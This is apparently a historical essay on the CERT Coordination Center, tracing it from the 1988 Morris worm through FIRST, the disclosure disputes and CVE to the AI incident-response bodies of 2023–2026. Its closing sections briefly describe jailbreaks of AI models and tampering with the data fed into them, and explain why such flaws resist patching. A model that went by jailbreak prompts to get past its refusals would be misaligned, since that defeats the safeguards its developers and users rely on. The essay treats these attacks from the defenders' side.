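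Fields had another meeting that day, as a member of a Pentagon team reviewing the worm under Diane Fountaine, the official who had alarmed the database companies in 1986. Patrick Gallagher, director of the National Computer Security Center, also sat on the team. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) recommends that NIST and Gallagher's organisation jointly design a national centre, staffed day and night. It describes the SEI's work for DARPA as a prototype and recommends it as a model for the national centre. Fields, Gallagher and others cleared the report by telephone on 18 November. If the wording did not change afterwards, the SEI project was under way within four days of the conversation that Druffel and Scherlis remember, which makes their date believable.

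Officials had thus considered three plans within a week, and what DARPA announced in December was more modest than any of them:

| Plan | Who would run it | Whom it would serve | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-mortem meeting, 8 November | A centre supported by NIST and NSA | Government and private networks | Might grow into a national command centre |
| Scherlis and Squires's memo, 8 November | A small staff and senior officers, with members from many agencies | Defence and research, starting with the internet | Enough, through the senior officers, for a fast response |
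| Pentagon team, 14 November | A centre designed by NIST and the National Computer Security Center | The whole country, mainly unclassified systems | Access to senior decision-makers |
| CERT, announced 6 December | The SEI, with DARPA's money | Research users of the internet | None |

The Pentagon continued to pursue the bigger plan after CERT opened. On 20 December, two weeks after DARPA's announcement, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci asked Secretary of Commerce William Verity to have NIST work with the National Computer Security Center on "a central coordination center" (Department of Defense, 1988). The following June, CERT was running as a prototype, but the system it was meant to test did not yet exist. GAO's list of the government's responses to the worm that month did not include the national centre. NIST was holding meetings to develop a model for agencies that wanted their own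 teams, and the National Computer Security Center was preparing reports.

The worm's role in the founding of CERT is much easier to establish than the role of *WarGames* in NSDD-145. Six days after the worm appeared, Scherlis and Squires cited it as the reason for their proposal, most of which addressed specific failures from that week. The hoax in May had given DARPA some practice, and people had been calling for better reporting of computer abuse since at least 1984, but neither had led to the creation of a team.

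### Four founding dates

Accounts of CERT date its founding to November 1988 or to 6, 12 or 13 December. Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Announces Partnership* gives November, as does a letter by Pethia that a hacker magazine reprinted (Phreak_Accident, in *Phrack World News*). GAO gives "mid-November". The November dates must refer to the agreement between Fields and Druffel, since nobody outside the government and the SEI could have called CERT before December.

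The magazine also reprinted the Pentagon's press release. The release and the questions and answers attached to it both have an official number and the date 6 December. A copy of the release from DARPA (1988) on a university server is dated 13 December, and CERT reposted the text with that date in 1989. Druffel says CERT began operating on 6 December but dates the press release 12 December. The numbered release is the best evidence because it is the version the Pentagon's press office issued. The later dates probably come from copies that people posted online the following week.

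DARPA and the SEI agreed on the team on 14 November and announced it on 6 December. At first "CERT" meant the whole network of experts, which the Pentagon planned would number more than 100, and the Coordination Center was the small office in Pittsburgh that would put them in touch with each other. As late as June 1989, DeHart (1989), a member of the office's staff, wrote that DARPA "is creating" a CERT and had established a coordination centre for it.

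### Why DARPA, a university institute and no powers

DARPA could act quickly because it had built the ARPANET, knew the researchers who had stopped the worm, and already sponsored the SEI. It needed only a contractor's agreement to go ahead. A centre under NIST and NSA would have needed two departments to cooperate, and the two agencies had not yet signed their memorandum on how to divide the work under the Computer Security Act. That division was a direct result of the fight over NSDD-145, and it did not fit a worm that infected military, civilian and university computers.

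Trust probably also influenced the choice of DARPA. Scherlis and Squires wrote that sites would discuss their own infections and vulnerabilities only with people who respected their privacy. NSA's evaluation centre would have struggled to win that trust after offending the researchers at Purdue over the worm's code. Neither the memo nor Druffel's history gives distrust of NSA as a reason, so this is an inference. But the operating principles that Druffel lists begin with "a non-government entity, a neutral broker, no regulatory authority", and include agreements to get around bureaucracy.

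DARPA involved NSA in planning CERT but chose another organization to answer the telephone. DARPA's press release gave NSA's National Computer Security Center and NIST "a leading role" in coordinating the creation of further teams, and Druffel says both contributed to the discussions about how CERT would work, as did the FBI and the Secret Service.

The choice of the SEI is harder to explain on technical grounds. Carnegie Mellon ran the institute under a defence contract to improve software development. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's own magazine, says DARPA chose it for its position among the government, industry and universities. But Berkeley and MIT had done most of the work on the worm, and Druffel acknowledges that CERT introduced the SEI to a broad range of security problems. DARPA argued in its release that this did not matter much, because no organisation could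 keep experts on every kind of computer and the office only had to know whom to call. Personal ties may have helped, since Scherlis had worked at Carnegie Mellon before he joined DARPA and later went back.

CERT had no authority over anyone, and DARPA could hardly have given it much, because the internet had no overall manager. The lack of authority was partly an advantage, because CERT would learn of break-ins mainly from victims, and a laboratory would be less willing to report an embarrassing intrusion to an office that could punish or disconnect it. But sites and software companies could ignore CERT's advice. GAO reported that CERT's staff knew they would have to earn enough credibility for people to follow their recommendations.

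### What opened in December

At the start, the Coordination Center consisted of one SEI employee, an administrative assistant and three part-timers borrowed from the institute's computer department. It had a telephone line answered at all hours, an email address and a growing list of contacts. Druffel says he and DARPA worked out its charter in the weeks after the agreement. Under the charter, the center would be a single, trusted point of contact for emergencies and a central place for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. It would also do research, make users more aware of security and serve as a model for other teams.

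*Bridge* and Pethia's letter describe how the staff handled a report. They first asked outside experts on the system involved how serious the problem was. They then helped the site close the hole and warned any other sites the same intruder might have reached. Sometimes they told a site about a break-in that its administrators had not noticed. If the cause was a flaw in a product, they reported it to the manufacturer. When users everywhere could act on a problem, the staff sent out an advisory describing it and the remedy.

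The first call came within hours of the announcement. Pethia told Claims Journal that a federal laboratory on the West Coast had found someone breaking into its computers and needed help finding where the intruders were getting in. The case took ten days, and Pethia still would not give details 25 years later.

GAO gives more detail on a series of break-ins from the same weeks, which involved FTPD, the Unix program that transferred files between internet sites. Berkeley had found a hole in FTPD and sent out a repair in October 1988, before the worm, but other Unix suppliers had not yet done so. Intruders can also learn from a published repair where the hole is. A Defense official thought the intruders had simply tried one machine after another until they found some without the repair.

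In November and December the intruders got into several sites, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and MITRE, the research contractor. MITRE's staff had installed Berkeley's repair on many of their computers, but not on the one the intruders entered. Livermore had installed it on its Berkeley machines, but the manufacturer of its other computers had not issued a repair, and the laboratory lacked the source code to write its own. The intruders added accounts and altered system programs so that they could return after somebody closed the hole. Investigators later identified them. Livermore fits Pethia's description of the first caller, though he did not name the laboratory.

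CERT issued its first advisory, about FTPD, before the end of December. It was more useful to sites like MITRE, where a repair existed but someone had missed a machine, than to Livermore, which had no repair to install. Manufacturers often left repairs for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months. They told GAO that sending a repair to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars and that they did not always know who their customers were. CERT therefore had to persuade manufacturers as well as warn users, and by 1991 dealing with manufacturers had become one of its regular jobs.

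### GAO's review and the first sister teams

GAO's report of June 1989 went to Edward Markey, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications. Markey had first requested the review on 14 October 1988, before the worm, and he and GAO later agreed that it would cover the worm. At the hearing on 20 July, GAO's Jack Brock explained the main finding, saying that many users had "no idea how to report the problem or to whom" (Brock, 1989, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks*).

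By then CERT had a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. GAO welcomed this but did not think it was enough. It wanted the president's science adviser to set up a group, drawn from the agencies that paid for the research networks, to set security policy for the whole internet, decide questions such as how to handle fixes for software holes, and keep the new response teams from duplicating each other's work. CERT could do none of this. CERT also expected to depend on DARPA's money only until users saw its value and other funding replaced it, probably in three to five years.

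Internet users now had someone to call in an emergency, but the science adviser's office did not intend to follow GAO's recommendation for a body to set security policy. The office said that any action would depend on a bill, not yet passed, to create a national research network. GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

DARPA said from the start that each large group of computer users might want its own team, because CERT would specialise in Berkeley Unix and serve researchers. The Energy Department began setting up its own team, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability, at Livermore in February 1989. *Emergency Response Teams*, an appendix to a 1991 National Research Council study, attributes this to the department's size. The department had more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, and some of them held classified information, which was outside CERT's remit.

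After DARPA founded CERT, the Defense Communications Agency opened another centre at SRI International, a research institute in California, because users of the military's unclassified network still had no central source of security repairs. The need for a second centre suggests that CERT, which the Pentagon had funded to protect researchers on the internet, began with a narrow remit.

The National Research Council added that none of these teams had yet faced an emergency as large as the worm, so it was still unclear, more than two years after the outbreak, whether they would do better than the informal group that had stopped it.

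### Early criticism

CERT was barely ready when DARPA announced it. In its answers for reporters, the Pentagon stated, "We are in the very early stages of gathering people for the CERT." Most of the experts who were supposed to do the technical work had not yet joined. Another worm that December would probably have swamped the office with calls, as the first had swamped Bostic at Berkeley. But the early announcement gave sites a phone number they needed, and at least one of them called it that night.

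Hackers had a different complaint. The compiler of *Phrack World News* reported that some people called CERT "Internet Police" and others called it "just stupid". He distrusted it because the government paid for it, though he gave it some credit for trying. "Internet Police" was misleading, since CERT could not order anyone to do anything, but *Phrack*'s readers had reason to care that it worked with the FBI.

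CERT could advise sites on how to prevent break-ins, but it could not check whether they followed the advice. In a March 1990 article in *Bridge*, Scherlis compared CERT to a fire department, whose response gets the attention while its prevention work does more good in the long run. According to the article, most of the incidents CERT handled came from lax password policies and sites' failure to install known repairs. Weak passwords had helped the worm to spread 16 months earlier, and the FTPD intruders had entered MITRE through a machine that lacked a repair. By March 1990 CERT had more than 600 contacts, and it was advising site managers to use programs that rejected easily guessed passwords and to keep up with published repairs.

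## From one response team to a worldwide network, 1989–2026

The new response teams had already handled one international emergency badly by March 1990, when Scherlis compared CERT to a fire department. In October 1989 a worm spread through DECnet, the networking system for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. It displayed a banner on infected machines in the name of "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", or WANK. Many of the machines belonged to NASA, which was about to launch Galileo, a space probe with a plutonium power supply. Protesters had tried to stop the launch.

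Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, describe how scientists at different sites took the worm apart separately and made small errors, which hid the fact that they were all studying the same program. Incident responders later concluded that they could have worked faster by sharing information "among trusted individuals". The people who fought the Morris worm had managed with telephone calls and Spafford's mailing list because many of them already knew each other. Such informal contact was less likely to work for a worm with victims around the world.

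CERT/CC and NIST had held a first workshop for response teams that summer, for which 79 people registered. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the CERT System. Nine of the 11 belonged to US government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of a network for space physicists. The name suggested an organisation run from Pittsburgh, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. When NIST announced FIRST to the press in March 1993, 16 of its 21 teams were still American and the other five were European.

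### Trust between people who knew each other

Response teams outside the United States often began after hackers used local networks to attack American computers. Two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA's machines, and the computing centre that ran the Danish research network tracked them down with help from CERT/CC and the police. The network then formed its own team in the summer of 1991. In 1992 hackers attacked American and European government sites from three Australian universities. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they did nothing. The Australian government refused to pay for a response team, but the universities started one in March 1993 on a very small budget.

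That team now calls itself AUSCERT. AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) says the team is widely recognised as the world's second CERT, but the US Energy Department's team and the Danish one were both older.

Two CERT/CC staff members, Barbara Fraser and Moira West-Brown, helped many of these teams get started. They relied heavily on personal contacts. At a conference in Amsterdam in July 1993, Fraser met Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who was setting up a team for Germany's academic network. They met again a month later at FIRST's annual meeting in St Louis, and Fraser soon vouched for the German team's application to join FIRST.

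FIRST's formal entry rules required a new team to get a nomination from an existing member, win approval from two-thirds of the steering committee, and explain whom it served and how it would communicate securely. These rules worked best for people who could get to meetings. FIRST did not hold an annual meeting in the eastern hemisphere until 1999. Japan and Korea had national teams by 1996 but joined only in 1998. The first South American teams joined in 2002 and the first African ones in 2010.

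By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, including 23 from the commercial sector, more than from any other. A task force on FIRST's future warned that companies might find it hard to cooperate, since they competed with each other and owed their customers confidentiality. In 1997 it wrote that maintaining trust would be "a major challenge" in a more open organisation. Slayton and Clarke think the worry about companies later faded. Many of the early responders had gone to work for companies themselves.

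### Standards and the Melissa virus

The responders first tried to solve the problem by writing down how a good team behaves. In July 1994, 41 people discussed the idea at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. In June 1998, their working group published RFC 2350, which recommended that every response team make public whom it served, where its authority came from, which incidents it handled and how others could contact it securely.

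In December 1998, West-Brown, Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, who had helped found the Dutch academic network's team, published a handbook on services and staff training. They considered a recruit's willingness to follow procedures much more important than technical experience. Ten years earlier, Scherlis and Squires had wanted to fill their team with the country's leading systems programmers.

The standard described how a team should behave, but it gave no way to tell whether a particular team behaved that way. The Melissa virus, which appeared on 26 March 1999, soon tested how well the teams worked together. It travelled in Microsoft Word documents, mailed itself to people in its victims' address books, and spread around the world faster than any earlier virus. CERT/CC took calls from countries as far apart as Canada, Qatar and New Zealand, and many other teams reposted its advisory.

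Learning what was happening elsewhere took much longer. FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarise the virus's activity worldwide. Kossakowski recalled that even then "most of the global map was blank." In 1988 university staff had cleaned up the Morris worm in two or three days, though on a much smaller internet. The teams of 1999 could distribute a warning well enough, but they still had no quick way to find out what an attack was doing worldwide.

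### Accreditation, training and shared data

In June 1999 West-Brown and Kossakowski argued in a draft report that no single organisation could gain the trust of every nation, and that teams should coordinate at several levels instead. Events in Europe that year supported their argument. EuroCERT, a pilot coordination centre that the British academic network ran for Europe, closed in September after two years. Some teams had wanted it only to pass on messages, others had expected it to work on incidents, and several thought it competed with them.

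Kossakowski and Stikvoort then designed a service called Trusted Introducer, which opened in September 2000. It listed any team that other teams acknowledged as genuine. For a fee, it also checked whether teams followed good practice and accredited those that did. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams and accredited eight, and by 2006 it had listed 92 and accredited 48. The two men's companies ran the service and won every later call for proposals. Stikvoort called accreditation a "boundary condition for trust" because he thought people still had to build trust personally.

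Training had a similar social purpose. European teams thought CERT/CC's course materials were too expensive, so they wrote their own, and the European Commission funded courses from July 2002 to June 2005. The course lasted two days, but the students wanted more time to get to know each other, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

Teams in Asia and the Pacific built a separate system because they had different needs. In 2003, 15 teams from 12 economies founded APCERT, a regional association that also translated for its members during incidents. Its steering committee accredited teams for free because many came from poor countries. In 2004, when patriotic hackers in China and Korea were often attacking Japanese sites, Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise.

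The attempt to automate the work was the least successful. In 2000 European teams started on IODEF, a common format that would let computers exchange incident reports. It became an internet standard only in December 2007, and by then it had so many options that two teams still had to agree on how to use it. Stikvoort joked that he "could define my mother-in-law using IODEF." Most teams continued to exchange data slowly, with partners they trusted. They had much more success with encryption. PGP, a freely available program, let teams that had never met check who had sent a message and keep its contents private. From 1998 FIRST required applicants to supply a PGP key.

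The process took about 15 years, from CERT/CC's opening in December 1988 to the regional accreditation and training schemes of 2000 to 2005. Slayton and Clarke conclude that these schemes partly replaced personal trust, but mostly within regions. Their evidence is better on how the institutions formed than on how well they worked. They interviewed 17 early leaders, who had reason to value what they had built, and found little in CERT/CC's archive except press clippings and its publications. They give no later figure to compare with the four days FIRST needed in 1999. In 2019, Chaudhary still described the response to large attacks as a "patchwork" of public and private bodies that depended on professional relationships.

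### What CERT/CC's incident counts measured

From its first weeks until the end of 2003, CERT/CC published the number of incidents that people reported to it each year:

| Year | Incidents | Year | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | 1996 | 2,573 |
| 1989 | 132 | 1997 | 2,134 |
| 1990 | 252 | 1998 | 3,734 |
| 1991 | 406 | 1999 | 9,859 |
| 1992 | 773 | 2000 | 21,756 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 2001 | 52,658 |
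| 1994 | 2,340 | 2002 | 82,094 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 2003 | 137,529 |

The incidents counted in the table vary too much for it to serve as a history of computer crime. According to a footnote in CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*, one incident could involve a single site or thousands, and some went on for more than a year. The whole Morris worm would therefore count as one incident, as would a student guessing passwords on one machine.

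The count also depended on whether victims recognised an attack, had heard of CERT/CC and bothered to report it. When the count more than doubled in 2001, a CERT/CC staff member told reporters that the increase was basically due to greater awareness of what counts as an incident, according to Datamation's *Steep Rise in Net Viruses, Software Security Flaws*. The internet was also growing, and up to 1995 most kinds of reported incident grew more slowly than it did, so the average site may have become safer while the total rose.

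CERT/CC stopped publishing its count of reports in 2004. It explained that automated attacks had become so common that the count was of little use for assessing their scope and impact.

The figures are a much better record of CERT/CC's workload. In 1995 it received 32,084 emails about incidents and other matters, and 3,428 hotline calls. In 2003, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *CERT/CC 2003 Annual Report* (2017), it received 542,754 emails but only a little over 934 calls, and handled an average of 377 incidents a day. Its staff had spent ten days on their first caller, but they could not spend that long on every incident at this volume. The institute had accepted that no single organisation could serve everyone, and CERT/CC was concentrating on widespread attacks, new techniques and threats to the internet's infrastructure.

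### The dispute over disclosure

CERT/CC's most controversial practice was keeping quiet about vulnerabilities. In its early years, it usually told the manufacturer about a flaw and withheld the details from the public until a repair was available. The rationale was that publishing earlier would alert intruders to a flaw that users could not yet fix, but CERT/CC could not force manufacturers to produce repairs quickly.

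In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where people described vulnerabilities in full, sometimes with a program that exploited them. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that serious intruders already knew about many of the flaws, and that an administrator who also knew could at least switch off the faulty service. They also thought that only publicity made manufacturers act.

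Both sides of the debate over publicizing security flaws could have cited the events of 1988. Private warnings had not persuaded Berkeley to turn off sendmail's debug mode, which was a good argument for publicity. But publishing the FTPD repair had not protected sites that failed to install it.

In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it would publish a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the manufacturer had a fix. It could publish sooner if intruders were already using the flaw, or later if a repair required changing an established standard. CERT/CC acknowledged that 45 days could be a tough deadline for a large company. The rule gave manufacturers time to prepare a repair but stopped them from keeping a flaw quiet indefinitely by doing nothing.

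The form of publication still depended partly on whether users could do something about the flaw. The Software Engineering Institute lists the existence of a patch or workaround among the criteria for a full advisory. In 2003, CERT/CC received 3,784 vulnerability reports, some of which probably concerned the same flaw. It issued 28 advisories that year, and 255 shorter vulnerability notes on flaws that did not meet the criteria.

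Timely advisories often failed to protect people. In July 2002 CERT/CC described serious flaws in Microsoft's database software, and six months later the Slammer worm exploited one of them and slowed networks across the internet. In 2003 CERT/CC warned of flaws in another Microsoft product, and within two weeks it received reports of widespread attacks on them. Many users had not installed the fixes, just as MITRE had missed one machine in 1988. A disclosure rule can affect when manufacturers produce a fix, but has much less influence on when customers install it.

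The public disclosure practised on Bugtraq did not fully prevail either. Schmidt (2014), in *Secrecy versus Openness*, found that experts who deal with large internet attacks had become less open since the early years. They still collaborated across organisations much as open-source programmers do, but shared less with outsiders.

### The move into government

The United States got a national centre for responding to computer attacks in September 2003, when the Department of Homeland Security created US-CERT in partnership with CERT/CC. The Pentagon had asked for one nearly 15 years earlier. Civilian agencies had had a smaller centre, FedCIRC, since the 1990s. The Morris worm had not been enough to produce a national body, and US-CERT was instead created as part of the reorganisation of government after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

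CERT/CC stayed in Pittsburgh and kept its own name. In 2004 its advisories became part of US-CERT's alerts, so the government took over its most public job. In 2018 Congress turned the part of the Department of Homeland Security that handled this work into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps federal agencies, companies and operators of power and water systems defend themselves.

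Governments abroad also built national teams, often inside a ministry or security agency. By 2025 more than 800 teams belonged to FIRST, according to AUSCERT, but their abilities and legal powers varied greatly. National teams can often compel regulated companies to report incidents. AUSCERT says this power can make companies and the public see the teams as an arm of state surveillance, which discourages cooperation. AUSCERT is independent and funded by members' subscriptions, so it has an interest in making this argument, but CERT/CC's founders had also wanted a body without regulatory powers.

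### The CVE funding scare of April 2025

Response teams also came to depend on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the research contractor MITRE has run since 1999. It gives each publicly known vulnerability a number so that people in different places can tell they are discussing the same flaw, which had been difficult during the WANK worm outbreak. Security software, government warnings and national databases all use the numbers.

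On 15 April 2025 news broke that MITRE's government contract for CVE would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the existing list would stay online but MITRE would add nothing new. A MITRE executive warned of damage to national databases, security products, incident response and critical infrastructure. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA, which pays for CVE, extended the contract late that night.

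CISA later said that there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". That may be true, but the catalogue still depended on one agency completing its paperwork on time, and a lapse in the contract would have affected users in the same way whatever the cause.

The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. According to unnamed sources, CVE has also moved from discretionary money to a protected line in CISA's budget. The same article, as carried by the magazine CSO (2026), quotes minutes in which officials assured CVE's board in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March".

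It is less clear who should control the catalogue in the long run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the US government has always been CVE's only funder and proposes that other countries share the cost and the governance. CISA's *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to Lead the CVE Program* rejects private control, arguing that companies would put their shareholders ahead of national security. That is a reasonable objection to privatisation, but not to sharing the work with other governments.

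### CVE, CISA and CERT/CC in late 2026

AI has since made CVE's work much harder by finding vulnerabilities faster than people did. FIRST had forecast about 66,000 new CVE entries for 2026, but the total passed that number in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026). In *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, O'Flaherty (2026) gives a newer forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research.

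DefectDojo sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it profits from alarm, but the count is public. Like CERT/CC's old incident figures, the count measures what people find and report. Many of the flaws behind a record year for CVE entries had probably been there for years, so the record does not mean programmers wrote worse software. But attackers can use AI too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds a measurable change in the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

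In September CISA responded by publishing a framework for what it calls CVE's "Quality Era". *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the framework as an effort to improve the catalogue's data while the volume rises. The same month CISA said it was moving to VINCE-NT, a more automated system for coordinating vulnerability reports, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). In August NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database builds on CVE entries, had asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

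The government also has an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports experts' view that officials had promised too much for it, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. In 1988 sites mostly lacked information about flaws and repairs. A small water company in 2026 can get plenty of that information but has nobody to install the repairs, so help with choosing priorities would be useful.

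AI has also reopened the disclosure dispute. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, argues that faster discovery is no reason to abandon a process that depends on people and trust. Red Hat wants time to repair flaws in its own products. But a waiting period protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw. If AI lets several people find the same flaw within days of each other, 45 days of silence will protect users less than it did in 2000.

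CISA is facing this with far fewer people. According to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025), the agency planned in April 2025 to remove about 1,300 people, including roughly half its full-time staff. The actual losses were smaller. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs by August 2026. Democratic members of Congress asked GAO that month to examine the effects.

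The reasons were largely political. President Donald Trump had dismissed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 for saying that year's election was secure, and conservatives accused the agency of suppressing their views. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from CISA's budget, and that Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million. In late August CISA stopped offering operators of critical infrastructure six kinds of free security assessment, which it called redundant. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier cyber policy, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles security in his spare time.

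CISA still funds CVE and is replacing its reporting system, so Lewis's view that it no longer functions is too strong. But its recovery looks fragile. About 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The president's 2027 budget would cut the agency again. McKay puts the request at $386 million below the 2025 level, while *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports a further cut of $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs. The two figures may use different baselines. In mid-November the agency still had only an acting director, and the White House had left it off its new AI task force.

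Leiserson (2026) urged Congress to "shore up our institutions" before AI-enabled attacks got worse. His testimony to two House subcommittees, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, was published in early December. He works for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has long pressed for stronger cyber agencies, but the staffing figures support his concern.

CERT/CC is still at work. On 16 November 2026 it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, a note on a flaw in how several companies' programs handle file names on Apple computers. The programs treat "ß" and "ss" as different when they check which files to protect, but Apple's file system can treat them as the same, so an attacker can use one spelling to overwrite a file saved under the other. Because the flaw affected several companies' products, no single manufacturer could have warned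 all the users. DARPA gave the office this sort of job in 1988. In 2023 CERT/CC's parent institute set up a similar team for AI, the AISIRT.

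## The first AI incident-response bodies, 2023 to mid-2026

The Software Engineering Institute's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) began work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. No single event comparable to *WarGames* or the Morris worm prompted its creation. Its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, cited a steady rise in attacks on AI systems and in attacks that used AI. Carnegie Mellon University (2023) announced the team on 28 November and linked it to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, although the team was already at work when Biden signed the order on 30 October.

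The announcement gave AISIRT a broad remit, from commercial platforms to critical infrastructure and defence. At a security-industry conference in 2024, its leaders described a narrower focus on systems that defence and national-security organisations use. They had modelled the team on ordinary computer security incident response teams. One part handles incidents, and the others supply tools for finding vulnerabilities, a procedure for managing them and a service for tracking threats. Like CERT/CC in 1988, the team calls in outside specialists as needed. People report AI flaws to it through CERT/CC's existing web form.

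The team's workload is hard to tell. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Touhill, who directs the institute's CERT division, mentions "numerous reports" but gives no figure. Some concerned tampering with data on its way into AI systems, and others scans by people trying to work out how a model was built. All the reports were under embargo, so outsiders could not use them to judge the team. Touhill added that some of the problems were "self-inflicted wounds", because developers in a hurry had skipped standard good practices in software engineering.

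That fits the main lesson he and McIlvenny reported after six months, that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and existing security procedures mostly apply. But they also said adequate tools for finding AI vulnerabilities did not exist yet, and McIlvenny expected at least 20 per cent of the team's structure to change. Touhill said AI systems are so large and complicated that responders struggle to tell an attack from a defect, and that a system that keeps learning from new data may never return to the state it was in when it failed.

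### Flaws that a patch may not close

One threat McIlvenny and Touhill described was a memory leak in the software that runs graphics processors, the chips most AI models run on. An attacker could use the leak to read sensitive information. This is an ordinary vulnerability, since a programmer can find and fix the faulty code and send out a patch.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike most software flaws, it usually can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The developer can train the model further or filter out the prompt, but a reworded prompt may still work, and further training may change the model in other ways.

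Repairs to AI models are also harder to test. Microsoft explains that responders have traditionally replayed an attack, found the defect and shown that the same input no longer causes the failure. A model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so one successful replay is weak evidence that the repair worked. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, concludes that patching and fixed procedures are not enough and that organisations should invest more in detecting failures.

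Jailbreaks also fit badly into the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An entry normally names the affected product and its versions, but one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. CERT/CC staff at Carnegie Mellon University were already asking what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021). In *Patch, Track, Repeat*, Cisco Talos searched the catalogue for AI-related terms and found 330 entries for 2025, up from 168 the year before, but warned that CVE data do not capture jailbreaks or the extraction of a model's training data. The count therefore reflects flaws in the software around AI models more than the models' behaviour.

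*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued for a disclosure process that covered flaws in the models themselves as well as security vulnerabilities. A separate catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, already existed but stayed small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerabilities in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023.

### Collecting reports

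Other organisations collect reports after harm has happened. A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and includes near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that searches reputable news media for incidents. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

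Like CERT/CC's old incident counts, these databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other dangerous industries have such systems. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Companies therefore cannot rely on their own software to catch every incident, and a public database that depends on the news will miss failures that stay inside a company.

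Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default, so a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company.

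After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws. It makes reporting easier by letting people fill in one form and choose which developers, databases and coordinators receive it, but the recipients still decide whether to act on it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one route leads to CERT/CC, where CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review the report and, if necessary, arrange disclosure to every affected company. They can also issue CVE numbers. McIlvenny, who helped develop the system, thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported for lack of such a route.

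### Sharing warnings

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking, electricity and other industries already had such centres, whose members warn each other about attacks. The new one would share information about threats to AI security among operators of critical infrastructure.

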